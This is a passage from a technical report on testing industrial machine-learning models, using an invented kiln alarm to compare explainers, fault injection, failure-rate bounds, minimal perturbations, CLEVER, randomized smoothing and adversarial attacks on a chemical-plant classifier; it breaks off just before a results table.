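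They compared five explainers on the clean evaluation data. Three measured effects: the plain gradient, the gradient averaged over the 10 nearest neighbours, and a local form of ALE. With 10 neighbours and 50 bins, most of the ALE bins would have been empty, but a Gaussian weighting let each neighbour count towards nearby bins too. The other two explainers were LIME and SHAP with default settings.

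To compare such different numbers, Kantz and colleagues multiplied each input's attribution by the input's value and rescaled the results for each sample to run from 0 to 1. They did the same with the true sensitivities. The score is

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \bigl(\bar w_{ij} - \bar w_{ij}^{*}\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar w_{ij}$ is the rescaled attribution of input $j$ for sample $i$ and $\bar w_{ij}^{*}$ is the rescaled truth. A perfect explanation scores 1.

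The averaged gradient and local ALE did best, particularly with LightGBM, and held up well under increasing noise as long as the model still predicted well. When the predictions got worse, so did the explanations of effects. This is expected, because an explainer describes what the model has learned, which may not match the furnace's behaviour. A little noise in the training data improved LightGBM's scores, and the authors suggest that it smoothed the gradients. LIME and SHAP did not recover the true sensitivities well, even without noise.

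The study cautions that part of this gap comes from the score, which favours methods that measure effects. The kiln example shows how strong this bias can be. With readings of 190, 190 and 60, the true slopes are 0.04, 0 and 0.02, while the exact Shapley values against the plant's averages are −0.4, 0 and 0.2. These are correct contributions, since a cool kiln lowers the model's score, but they get only 0.18 on this formula. For the examined case, with readings of 210, 210 and 60, the exact Shapley values get a perfect 1, although SHAP is no more accurate there. The study is good evidence against reading SHAP values as sensitivities, but little evidence about whether they are good contributions.

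The random baseline depends on the number of inputs. Kantz and colleagues fed random data to models of a small invented function with two inputs and found that the explainers scored about 0.55. The exception was neural networks trained on pure noise, which reached about 0.75 with effect-based explainers, though this varied a lot. With two inputs, rescaling always sets one to 0 and the other to 1, so each sample scores either 1 or 0 and guessing should average 0.5. With six inputs, two sets of random normal numbers would score about 0.74 on the same formula. A furnace score of 0.7 could therefore be no better than chance, even though it is well above 0.55.

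Only the training data in this study was noisy. The results show which explainers recover a process from poor records, but not what happens when the reading being explained is noisy.

### Newer versions of LIME

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many variants of LIME and sorts the problems they address into five groups: samples that aren't local enough, surrogates that don't match the model, explanations that people struggle to read, results that vary, and slow computation. Recent variants mostly change either the surrogate or the samples.

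In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) replace the linear surrogate with a decision tree, smooth the tree's sharp thresholds, and then adjust them by gradient descent. They explained a neural network on eight public datasets and measured the share of variance in its output that each surrogate reproduced. The new surrogate beat the linear one on seven. On California housing prices, the share rose from 0.297 to 0.960, but an ordinary decision tree already reached 0.890, so most of the gain came from switching to a tree. On housing prices in Ames, Iowa, the share fell from 0.865 to 0.713. Repeated explanations also agreed somewhat less with each other, especially on images of handwritten digits.

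*Beyond Linear Surrogates* also uses a non-linear surrogate, and reports smaller errors than LIME and another variant, LEMON, on all its datasets and classifiers.

A better surrogate doesn't necessarily give a better attribution. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define the explanation as the surrogate's gradient at the case. A surrogate that copied the kiln alarm perfectly would have a gradient of zero for $T_2$ there. The engineer would have to look at the surrogate's output further from the case, or at the rules in its tree, to find the disagreement term.

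*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) changes the samples instead. It adds a little noise to the case to get a set of starting points. From each one, it searches for a small change that flips the model's label, then for another that flips it back. The resulting pairs of points lie close to the decision boundary on opposite sides, and a linear classifier fitted to them approximates the boundary near the case.

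Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 neural networks, three for each of six datasets. The most faithful version averaged an $R^2$ of 0.906, against 0.502 for LIME. Three of ABLE's four versions, including this one, need the model's gradients. The fourth needs only the model's outputs, so it would suit a sealed model. It averaged an $R^2$ of 0.831 and took 2 to 4 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for LIME. When the case changed slightly, the lists of most important inputs from three of the four versions changed less than those from GLIME, the steadiest of the older methods.

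The fidelity scores are not fully comparable because each method was scored on samples from its own neighbourhood. Narrowing the neighbourhood alone raised the kiln's linear fit from 23% to 91%. Neighbourhood size mattered much less within ABLE, where increasing the radius from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the average $R^2$ only from 0.908 to 0.890 in the setting with the most points. Some of ABLE's advantage is therefore probably real, but measuring how much would require testing the methods on shared samples.

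On the kiln, ABLE should find what the other methods miss. The nearest part of the alarm's boundary is where $T_1$ has risen and $T_2$ has fallen far enough for the disagreement term to matter. The slopes there are 1.4 for $T_1$, −1.0 for $T_2$ and 0.1 for the flow, per process standard deviation, so $T_2$ ranks as the second most important input. The coefficients show which readings could change the decision and in which direction, but not how far they would have to move.

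## Injecting noise and sensor faults

Fault injection alters recorded inputs as a real fault would and measures how the model's outputs change. It shows how often the output goes wrong under faults that plant operators should expect, whereas an attribution summarises each input's effect on the output around one case.

### Running the test

The tester should first choose cases from records that the model didn't train on. They should cover each part of the operating domain, including conditions where the output is close to a limit. With the invented kiln at its averages of 200, 200 and 50, ordinary sensor noise sets off the alarm in about 2 of every million draws. In the examined case of 210, 210 and 60, it does so in about 0.2% of draws, roughly a thousand times as often.

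Testers should add each fault to the data at the point where it would enter in the plant, before any filtering, averaging or filling of gaps. Zhuang and colleagues, for example, reduce each flight in an aircraft-engine dataset to the averages of its sensor readings. Averaging 100 readings leaves a constant offset unchanged but cuts independent noise to a tenth, so adding the noise after averaging would make the test ten times as severe.

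The tester then raises the severity in steps, starting from zero, where the outputs must match the originals exactly (if they don't, the test software has a bug). Reusing the same random draws at every step and only scaling them up helps, because differences between steps then come from the severity rather than from chance. The tester plots error against severity for each fault and marks the largest severity in the specification. If the error climbs steeply just beyond that mark, the model has little margin.

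The severity of the injected faults should be based on plant records if possible. Technicians who recalibrate a thermocouple often write down how far off it was, and a few years of those notes show how much drift to expect. Network logs show how many readings go missing and for how long.

After testing the faults one at a time, the tester combines them. Eight faults at five severities make 40 settings, but testing them in pairs makes 700, so the tester usually has to choose which pairs to run. Faults with a common cause, such as a shared power supply, are worth pairing. Sensor noise is always present, so every other fault should be tested with it. The kiln's specification requires that the alarm not sound when $T_1$ reads up to 4 °C high. That error alone raises the score only to 0.76, but with ordinary noise on all three readings as well, the alarm sounds in about 10% of draws.

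### Performance drop and failure rate

One way to measure the damage is the drop in overall performance. With $L$ as the error measure and $y$ as the true value, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Bigl[L\bigl(f(x'_k),\,y_k\bigr) - L\bigl(f(x_k),\,y_k\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Measuring a model's error under injected noise or sensor faults requires true labels. For a forecasting model, the plant eventually records the true value anyway. For a soft sensor, someone has to take a laboratory measurement, and for a model that predicts remaining life, nobody knows the true value until the component fails.

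The alternative is the *failure rate*, the share of cases in which the output breaks the tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|f(x'_k) - f(x_k)| > \epsilon\,\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a classifier, the condition is that the label changes. This needs no true labels, so the tester can use last week's records. However, it takes the model's original output as the reference, and it only makes sense for faults that ought to leave the output alone.

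The two measures can disagree for a regressor as well as for a classifier. Suppose a remaining-life model has a tolerance of 10 hours, and a fault raises one estimate in 100 by 200 hours. The average absolute error rises by at most 2 hours, but the fault could leave 1% of components in service after they should have been replaced. If a different fault raises every estimate by 9 hours, the failure rate is zero, but the average error may rise by 9 hours.

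### How much a clean result proves

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, the limit is about $4.6/n$.

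In the examined case, ordinary noise triggers the kiln alarm in about 0.18% of draws, so a test of 100 draws has about an 83% chance of producing no alarms. The tester could then claim only that the rate is below 3%. At 3%, an alarm that computes its score once a minute could give 43 false alarms a day.

The specification allows 1 alarm in 10,000 trials. To support a claim that the alarm meets this limit, the tester needs 30,000 draws with no alarms. This alarm would go off about 55 times in that many draws, which is 18 times the allowed rate. It stays silent when every reading is within two noise standard deviations of the case, but about 13% of draws have at least one reading outside that range.

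The draws also have to be independent. Running the same case a thousand times with the same 4 °C offset and no noise counts as one test, because the answer can't change. Overlapping windows from one time series are less obviously dependent. If a model takes 96 hourly readings as input, two windows that start an hour apart share 95 of them. A year of records holds thousands of such windows but only 91 that don't overlap.

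The limit applies only to the kind of perturbation the tester sampled. Thirty thousand samples of sensor noise without a failure would not show how the model handles a stuck valve.

### Why noise can't stand in for drift

Suppose $T_2$ drifts by 1 °C a week while the kiln stays at 210 °C. After ten weeks its error reaches 10 °C, which sets off the alarm. A noise test would almost never include an error that large, because ordinary noise produces one only about once in 1.7 million draws.

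A drifting thermocouple's error also stays almost the same from one reading to the next, whereas each noise error is independent of the one before. Suppose the plant tries to reduce false alarms by requiring three high scores in a row. Noise would then trigger the alarm about 6 times in a billion, so the new design would do very well in a noise test. The drifting thermocouple would still trigger it, because the error would still be there a minute later. A model that averages over a long window likewise removes most of the noise but none of the drift.

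Stronger noise wouldn't fix the test. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 °C would often push $T_2$ far enough, but it would represent a very erratic instrument, and the engineer couldn't use the resulting failure rate to decide how soon to recalibrate.

The table combines drift in $T_2$ with ordinary noise on all three readings:

| Weeks of drift | Score without noise | Alarm rate with noise, $T_2$ reading low | Alarm rate with noise, $T_2$ reading high |
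|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.0% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.60 | 12% | 4.3% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 28% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |

After four weeks, a test of drift alone shows no effect, and noise alone sets off the alarm at 0.2% of readings. If the drift makes $T_2$ read low, the two together set off the alarm at 4.1% of readings, or about 59 times a day. The direction of the drift matters because noise that raises $T_1$ always raises the first term of the score, but it widens the gap between the thermocouples only if $T_2$ reads low.

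### A benchmark of eight sensor faults

Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a large scale in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*. They used four sets of hourly records: air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer, and lane occupancy on Californian freeways. The models received 96 hours of readings and forecast one quantity for the next 6 hours (air quality and the turbine) or every channel for the next 96 hours (the transformer and lane occupancy).

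Windmann and colleagues altered only the inputs and compared the forecasts with what actually happened. They applied eight faults, one at a time, at severities from 0 to 1:

| Fault | At full severity |
|---|---|
| Drift | Constant offset of 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Signal shrinks to 25% |
| Noise | Gaussian, 1 standard deviation |
| Spike | One reading per affected channel rises by 7.5 standard deviations |
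| Time stretch | Half the window plays at a fifth of normal speed |
| Time compression | Half the window plays at ten times normal speed |
| Stuck sensor | Frozen for all but the first reading |
| Missing data | All channels lose about half the window, and the last value fills the gap |

For the first seven, the number of affected channels also rises with severity, up to half of the channels. The "drift" doesn't grow over time, so this report calls it a bias.

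The standard deviations measure each channel's variation in the training data. For the kiln thermocouples, that would be about 10 °C, so the strongest offset would be 7.5 °C. This offset would set off the alarm if applied to $T_1$, but applying it to $T_2$ would only bring the score to 0.75. The benchmark's strongest "drift" would therefore miss the failure that the plant reaches after ten weeks.

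For each model, Windmann and colleagues drew 10,000 test windows and, for each window, a new random severity for every fault. They averaged the squared errors for each fault and divided the largest average by the error on clean data. The turbine's test period is only about 5,200 hours long, enough for about 54 non-overlapping histories, so the 10,000 windows provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent windows would.

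| Records | Model | Error on clean data | Error under its worst fault | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine | ModernTCN (convolutional network) | 0.336 | 0.397 | 1.18 |
| Turbine | GRU (recurrent network) | 0.346 | 0.368 | 1.06 |
| Freeway | PatchTST (transformer) | 0.453 | 0.759 | 1.68 |
| Freeway | ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.728 | 1.27 |
| Freeway | Chronos-2 (general forecaster, not trained on these records) | 0.602 | 1.150 | 1.91 |
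| Freeway | Repeating the previous day | 1.270 | 1.537 | 1.21 |

On the turbine data, the model with the lowest clean error did worse than GRU once a sensor failed. On the freeway data, PatchTST was clearly the best model on clean data but slightly worse than ModernTCN under faults.

The ratio can mislead when read alone. On the freeway records, repeating the previous day has a much better ratio than PatchTST, but its error under faults is twice as large. The faults added similar amounts to both errors, 0.27 and 0.31, and the ratios differ mainly because the errors were so different to begin with. Windmann and colleagues therefore report all three numbers, and they recommend prioritizing the error under faults when the size of the error matters.

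The most damaging fault also varied between datasets. Noise and other errors in the values usually did most harm on the air and turbine records, and stuck or missing readings did most harm on the other two. The kind of plant doesn't fully explain this. When Windmann and colleagues had the transformer models forecast only the oil temperature over 96 hours, instead of all seven channels, the worst fault for all seven models changed from lost readings to wrong values, even though the sensors and injected faults were the same. An engineer therefore can't assume that the worst fault for one model will also be the worst for another model using the same instruments.

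No remedy worked in every case. Adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to increase its error, lowered the average ratio by 0.136 on the air records and 0.059 on the turbine data, but raised it by 0.023 on the freeway data. A method that rescales each input window would have looked like an improvement in a test on clean freeway data alone, where it reduced the error by 0.063, but it increased the error under the worst fault by 0.071.

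Windmann and colleagues took the kinds of fault from published studies of real sensors. They used reported sizes, such as aerospace gain errors of 0.3 to 0.7, as a rough guide for some severities, but did not set the severities from plant data. They describe the final limits as standardised stress settings and say that the scores can't be used to determine safe operating limits. The best model for a plant can also depend on how severe its faults usually are. When the researchers made mild faults more common, lowering the average severity from a half to a third, PatchTST overtook ModernTCN on the freeway data, with an error under faults of 0.624 against 0.666.

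Reversing the direction of the offsets and spikes made almost no difference, unlike on the kiln. Windmann and colleagues didn't test combined faults, so the benchmark doesn't show whether pairs such as noise and drift are much worse than either fault alone.

### Predicting robustness without testing

This testing takes time, so it would be useful to predict from the data which models will be fragile. Benedick, Robert and Le Traon (2021) tried this in *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings* for classifiers that label a time series from a single sensor.

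The researchers began with twenty public sensor datasets and seven learning algorithms, six of them neural networks. They trained each combination five times, kept the best of the five, and discarded every model with an accuracy of 90% or less, because nobody would deploy such a model. That left 53 models on thirteen datasets.

Benedick and colleagues injected two faults that unreliable networks cause. To simulate readings arriving in the wrong order, they swapped between 1% and 20% of the readings with others up to 10 positions away. In the second fault, readings get lost, and the software fills each gap with the average of the readings before and after. They repeated every setting five times, which made 13,250 altered datasets.

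Lost readings did little harm, with a few exceptions. On the FordA dataset, the accuracy of WEASEL (the only algorithm tested that isn't a neural network) fell by 21% to 41%. The generally small effect reflects the gap-filling as much as the models, since scattered losses are much easier to fill than a long outage.

Swapping readings reduced accuracy much more. At the highest setting, two deep convolutional networks, ResNet and FCN, lost about 30% accuracy on average. Three other networks lost only 3% to 5% on average, but those averages cover only the four to seven datasets on which the networks had passed the 90% filter, so the difference may partly reflect easier datasets.

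To test whether these results were predictable, Benedick and colleagues trained decision trees to classify faults by whether they would reduce a model's accuracy by more than 1%. The trees used the fault's settings and simple features of the dataset, such as its length, its number of classes and how strongly series within a class correlate. The researchers then collected new data from a light sensor on a model factory that sorts blue, white and red parts.

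The trees for swapped readings were right 12% to 43% of the time for the five neural networks, worse than random guessing, and 89% of the time for WEASEL. The trees for lost readings were right 80% to 100% of the time, but three of the six always gave the same answer, which was nearly always right because lost readings rarely mattered.

The ranking of the models also largely reversed on the factory data. The simplest network, which had lost about 3% on the public datasets, lost up to about 12%, while ResNet lost about 1%. An engineer who chose a model based on the public results could have picked one of the worst for this factory.

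This is good evidence that a robustness ranking from other people's data doesn't carry over reliably. It's weaker evidence that prediction is impossible, because Benedick and colleagues trained the trees on only a dozen datasets and checked them on one new one. They acknowledge that more data could give different results. They also chose the fault severities as parameters to explore, without measurements from a plant. The faults are realistic, since some network protocols neither restore the order of messages nor resend lost ones, but the study doesn't show that a factory would ever have 20% of its readings out of order.

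### Noise tests of remaining-life models

Papers that propose a new remaining-life model often include a short noise test, usually a much less thorough one. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2025) estimates the remaining life of bearings from vibration signals, using two public datasets recorded on laboratory rigs that wear bearings out quickly. One part of the network takes an image of the signal as input, and another takes features such as the signal's energy and dominant frequency.

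Razzaq and Zhao added three kinds of noise: Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, uniform noise between −0.003 and 0.05, and "salt-and-pepper" noise, which replaces random data points with the largest or smallest value in the dataset, with probabilities of 10% and 20%. On the first set of recordings, the estimates hardly changed. On the second, they got slightly worse under two of the three operating conditions. Under the third, Razzaq and Zhao report moderate robustness to salt-and-pepper noise and even better performance under the other two kinds.

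When an estimate improves under noise, the noise has happened to move it towards the truth, so the improvement isn't a sign of robustness. The movement would still count towards a failure rate if it exceeded the tolerance.

The uniform noise has a mean of 0.0235 and a standard deviation of 0.015, so it is mostly a constant offset with some noise on top. It is a useful test of bias, but a reader who took it for pure noise would misjudge which fault the model withstood. Training also included images with random noise added, so the test partly repeats the training conditions.

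The noise test covers only one bearing for each operating condition, and the choice of bearing could matter a great deal. Without added noise, the average error under one condition ranged from 0.078 to 0.213 across seven bearings, and the bearing chosen for the noise test had an error of 0.087. Razzaq and Zhao present the results in graphs and words but give no error figures for the noisy data. They tested most kinds of noise at only one level, so readers can't tell where the estimates would begin to fail.

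They give no plant data to justify the noise levels. A maintenance engineer would need to compare the 0.03 level with the noise of the accelerometer fitted to the machine, on the same scale as the model's input. The engineer would then need to test faults that added noise doesn't represent, such as a loose accelerometer.

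## Finding the smallest change that causes a failure

Random noise rarely produces the worst combination of errors. The invented kiln alarm is most likely to go off falsely when $T_1$ reads high, $T_2$ reads low and the flow reads high. If each error is equally likely to be high or low, one random set of errors in eight matches all three directions. For a window of 100 readings, the chance is one in $2^{100}$. To find out how much error a model can tolerate in the worst case, an engineer has to search for a combination of errors that causes a failure, or prove that none exists.

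The *minimal perturbation* of an input $x$ is the weakest change that makes the output fail:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x + \delta) \ne \text{label}(x), \quad x + \delta \in \mathcal{X},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of inputs that the tester allows. For a model that outputs a number, Hu and colleagues replace the condition on the label with $|f(x + \delta) - f(x)| \ge \epsilon$.

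The kiln's minimal perturbation can be worked out by hand. Start from the examined case of 210, 210 and 60, divide each change by that input's process standard deviation, and limit every scaled change to $r$ (an L-infinity limit). Each thermocouple can then move by $10r$ °C and the flow by $5r$ units. The highest score within the limit is

$$s = 0.6 + 0.5\,r + \max(0,\ 2r - 0.6),$$

which reaches 1 at $r = 0.40$. The readings there are $T_1 = 214$, $T_2 = 206$ and $F = 62$.

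For most models, nobody can directly calculate the smallest change that causes a failure, so testers look for upper and lower bounds on its size. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) distinguish the two in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Any change that causes a failure gives an upper bound, because the smallest one can't be larger. A lower bound, which a safety claim needs, requires a proof that every smaller change is harmless.

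### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

A *counterfactual* is a nearby input for which the model gives a different, specified output, and it serves as an explanation: "the alarm would have sounded if $T_1$ had read 7.1 °C higher." An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Programs that look for either one commonly minimise the same kind of sum,

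$$\|\delta\| + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}(x + \delta),$$

where the penalty is zero once the model gives the desired output and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derive limits on how far apart their results can be. Freiesleben (2022), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the concepts still differ in two ways. An adversarial example must receive the wrong label, whereas a counterfactual may receive the right one. Closeness to the original input also matters more for counterfactuals, because the existence of a nearer one makes a counterfactual a worse explanation but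 doesn't stop an adversarial example from working as an attack.

These positions are compatible because Pawelczyk and colleagues compare the programs' outputs, while Freiesleben is concerned with what people want from the programs. The search uses only the model's outputs, so it can't show whether the new label is wrong. As with the faulty thermocouple earlier, whether the input 214, 206 and 62 is an adversarial example depends on what the alarm is for.

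That minimum isn't much use to an operator as an explanation, because they would have to imagine three instruments shifting at once. Changing the fewest inputs gives a simpler explanation, involving only $T_1$. Mahalanobis distance, which treats changes that normally occur together as small, favours "the kiln is about 10 °C hotter". For testing robustness to independent instrument errors, there is no reason to prefer either of these changes. When the threat is tampering, unrealistic changes matter too, because someone who can write to the data system can enter combinations that the kiln would never produce.

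### What a search can find

If the model's gradients are available, the quickest search takes one step, moving each input by the full limit in whichever direction raises the chance of failure. On the kiln, the gradient at the case is zero for $T_2$, so this search moves only $T_1$ and $F$. It finds no alarm until the limit reaches 0.67, when the readings are 216.7, 210 and 63.3.

Taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one does slightly better. Once $T_1$ is more than 6 °C above $T_2$, the gradient for $T_2$ is no longer zero, and the search starts to lower $T_2$ as well. But a search that starts from the case can't reach that gap unless the limit is above 0.60. With a limit of 0.50, it would report no failure, even though one exists at 0.40.

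Two additions fix this, and both take little compute. The first is to start the search from random points within the limit. At a limit of 0.40, a quarter of these starts have $T_2$ low enough for the search to reach the failing combination, so ten starts would miss it about 6% of the time. The second is to raise the score as far as possible at a larger limit, then shrink all the changes in proportion until the alarm only just sounds. Shrinking the changes from the worst corner at 0.61 leads back to 0.40.

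If the tester can query a model but not inspect its internals, they can estimate gradients with finite differences or use a method that only compares outputs. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no small change causes a failure, because a better search might find one.

### Proving that no smaller change exists

A lower bound can come from the steepest slope. If the score has 0.4 left before the alarm sounds, and can't rise by more than $L$ per unit of perturbation, then the alarm is silent for every perturbation smaller than $0.4/L$. The number $L$ is a *Lipschitz constant*. For an L-infinity limit, it is the largest value of the scaled slopes added together without their signs:

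$$L = \max_{x'}\ \sum_i \left|\sigma_i\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}(x')\right|,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the process standard deviation of input $i$. Weng and colleagues prove the general version, for any norm and any number of classes, and extend it to networks made of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones alone). The kiln's disagreement term has the same kind of kink.

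The estimate depends on where the tester looks for the steepest slope. At the case itself, the scaled slopes are 0.4, 0 and 0.1, which gives $0.4/0.5 = 0.80$. This is twice the true minimum, so an engineer who relied on it would declare unsafe readings safe. The steepest slopes anywhere are 1.4, −1.0 and 0.1, and they occur where $T_1$ reads more than 6 °C above $T_2$. They give $0.4/2.5 = 0.16$, which is safe to rely on but less than half the true value.

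A compromise is to look for the steepest slope within a chosen distance $R$ and claim no more than $R$:

$$\text{lower bound} = \min\left(\frac{0.4}{L_R},\ R\right).$$

With $R = 0.30$, the gap between the thermocouples can't exceed 6 °C, so $L_R$ is 0.5 and the guaranteed bound is 0.30. With $R = 0.31$, the range includes the steep region and the bound falls back to 0.16. Each value of $R$ gives a valid bound, so it is worth trying several and keeping the largest bound.

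| Method | Result for the kiln | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the gradient at the case | 0.80 | No guarantee, and too high |
| One gradient step | 0.67 | Upper bound |
| Small steps from the case | Just above 0.60 | Upper bound |
| True minimum | 0.40 | Alarm sounds |
| Steepest slope within 0.30 | 0.30 | Guaranteed lower bound |
| Steepest slope anywhere | 0.16 | Guaranteed lower bound |

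*Formal verification* works from the model's own calculations. An exact method can split the kiln score into the three regions where it is linear and find the nearest alarm in each. With the thermocouples within 6 °C of each other, the alarm needs a limit of 0.80. It needs 0.40 when $T_1$ is higher by more than 6 °C, and 0.59 when $T_2$ is. The smallest, 0.40, is the exact answer. A network with $n$ ReLU units can have up to $2^n$ such regions, so exact methods become slow. Weng, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that checking one input to a network with a few hundred neurons could take a few hours. Tools now attempt harder problems, such as the convolutional networks for estimating remaining life in the 2026 verification competition described earlier.

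Faster methods calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain the output. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, in *Don't Lie to Me!*, divide them into forward methods, which carry ranges from the inputs to the output, and backward methods, which start from the output and express its limits in terms of the inputs. The simplest forward method replaces each number with an interval. In the case examined here, this gives an upper limit of exactly 0.40, because the same readings maximize all three terms of the score.

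That is partly luck. Suppose $T_2$ reads 214 and the other readings stay the same. The first term is now largest when $T_1$ is high, but the disagreement term is largest when $T_1$ is low. Interval arithmetic adds the two maxima as if $T_1$ could be high and low at once, so it guarantees only 0.24 when the true minimum is 0.35. Backward methods often give tighter bounds because they track which inputs each quantity depends on. If a fast method can't prove that a perturbation is harmless, either the model fails or the computed range is too wide, and the tester needs a search or an exact method to find out which.

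### CLEVER: an estimate of a lower bound

For a large network, finding the steepest slope with certainty may take too long. Weng and colleagues therefore proposed CLEVER, which estimates it from a sample. CLEVER calculates the gradient at many random points near the case, takes the largest values, and fits an extreme-value distribution to them to estimate the steepest slope. It then divides the margin by that estimate and, as before, caps the result at the sampling radius $R$.

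Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary fragile network, so that each input is rounded to the nearest step before the network receives it:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil c\,x \rceil}{c}.$$

Rounding to 255 steps per unit hardly affects the network's outputs. But the slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps between steps, which random samples almost never hit, so CLEVER treats the network as constant. The jumps violate CLEVER's assumption that the slope is limited, so Goodfellow replaces them with steep ramps, which can be narrow enough for any finite sample to miss.

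This is *gradient masking*, where a model has failures but its gradients are useless for finding them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree. It can also happen by accident. With the rounded kiln score from earlier, every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER returns $R$, whatever value the tester chose for it. Goodfellow's main practical worry is that the program gives no warning when this happens.

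In their reply, Weng and colleagues say they intended CLEVER for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, since the rounded input is nearly the same as the original. They tested this on an image network with 121 layers and found that neither coarser rounding of the colours nor image compression made the network look more robust. Rounding lowered the average score for the most easily confused label from 0.142 to 0.102, and compression lowered it to 0.115.

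The reply answers the staircase example for someone who has the network's code and knows about the staircase, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. It doesn't help an engineer who has only a sealed model or doesn't know that something is masking the gradients, and it doesn't turn the estimate into a guarantee. The comparison with attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. The average scores were all below the average size of the perturbations that a strong attack found, but those sizes are upper bounds on the true minimum, so a score can be below them and still be above the minimum.

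### Failure probabilities and smoothing

Sometimes the probability of a failure under a given kind of noise matters more than the smallest failing change. Estimating that probability by direct sampling is slow when failures are rare. At the kiln's average readings, for example, the alarm rate is about two in a million, and estimating it to within 10% takes about 50 million runs.

*Multilevel splitting* breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. The tester draws a sample, keeps the tenth with the highest scores, and makes small random changes to those to generate a new sample that stays above the same score. Repeating this five times reaches a level that noise exceeds once in 100,000 draws. If 20% of the last sample sets off the alarm, the estimate is

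$$0.1^5 \times 0.2 = 2 \times 10^{-6}.$$

With about 5,000 draws per level, or 30,000 altogether, the error would be about 10% if the draws were independent. They aren't fully independent, so a real test needs more draws. The method also relies on the score rising as inputs get closer to a failure, so it works poorly with a model that reports only a label.

*Randomized smoothing* provides a guarantee by changing the system under test. The new system runs the model on many noisy copies of each input and outputs the most common label. With two labels and Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, if a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gives the winning label, that label can't change under any perturbation with an L2 size below

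$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The model can be sealed and as complicated as the supplier likes.

In the kiln's examined case, the alarm stays silent on 99.82% of copies with ordinary sensor noise, so the smoothed alarm is robust to changes of up to 2.9 sensor-noise standard deviations. The tester has to estimate this share, $p$, from a sample of copies. If the alarm stays silent on all 100 copies in a sample, the 95% lower limit for $p$ is about 97%, which supports a radius of only 1.9 standard deviations.

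The guarantee applies only to the smoothed alarm, so it doesn't help if the plant runs the original one. It also covers only changes up to a certain L2 size, measured over the whole window of readings. For a long window, even a fairly large radius may allow only a very small change to each reading if all the readings change at once.

### Six attacks on a chemical-plant classifier

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024), Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues ran searches on three networks that diagnose faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use as a benchmark. The data covers 28 types of fault. Each input is a window of 32 time steps from 52 sensors, or 1,664 numbers. Without perturbation, the networks were right 89% to 91% of the time.

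The researchers standardised the data and set limits of 0.015 to 0.30 standard deviations on the size of each change. They used six attacks. One shifted every reading up or down at random by the full limit, and four used the network's gradients. The sixth needed only the network's recorded inputs and outputs. The researchers used these to train a substitute network to copy the original, searched for a damaging change on the substitute, and then applied that change to the original.

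One of the gradient attacks reduced the recurrent network's accuracy from 91% to 50% at the smallest limit, 0.015 standard deviations, so the minimal perturbation is no larger than that for at least 40% of the windows. This limit would be 0.15 °C on the kiln's thermocouples. The substitute attack reduced accuracy to 53% at a limit of 0.03, so keeping a model's internals secret offers little protection if its inputs and outputs are available.

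Random shifts of 0.06 standard deviations also cut this network's accuracy to 54%. An ordinary noise test would therefore have exposed the weakness. A plant would have reason to reject the network even if nobody tampered with it.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tried five defences and a combination of two of them. *Adversarial training* trains the network on perturbed inputs, as in the sensor-fault benchmark. An *autoencoder*, a second network, reconstructs a cleaner input. *Quantisation* rounds each reading to one of a fixed set of values, *gradient regularisation* penalises steep slopes during training, and *distillation* trains a copy of the network on the original's softened outputs. The table gives the convolutional network's accuracy. PGD is the attack that takes many small gradient steps.

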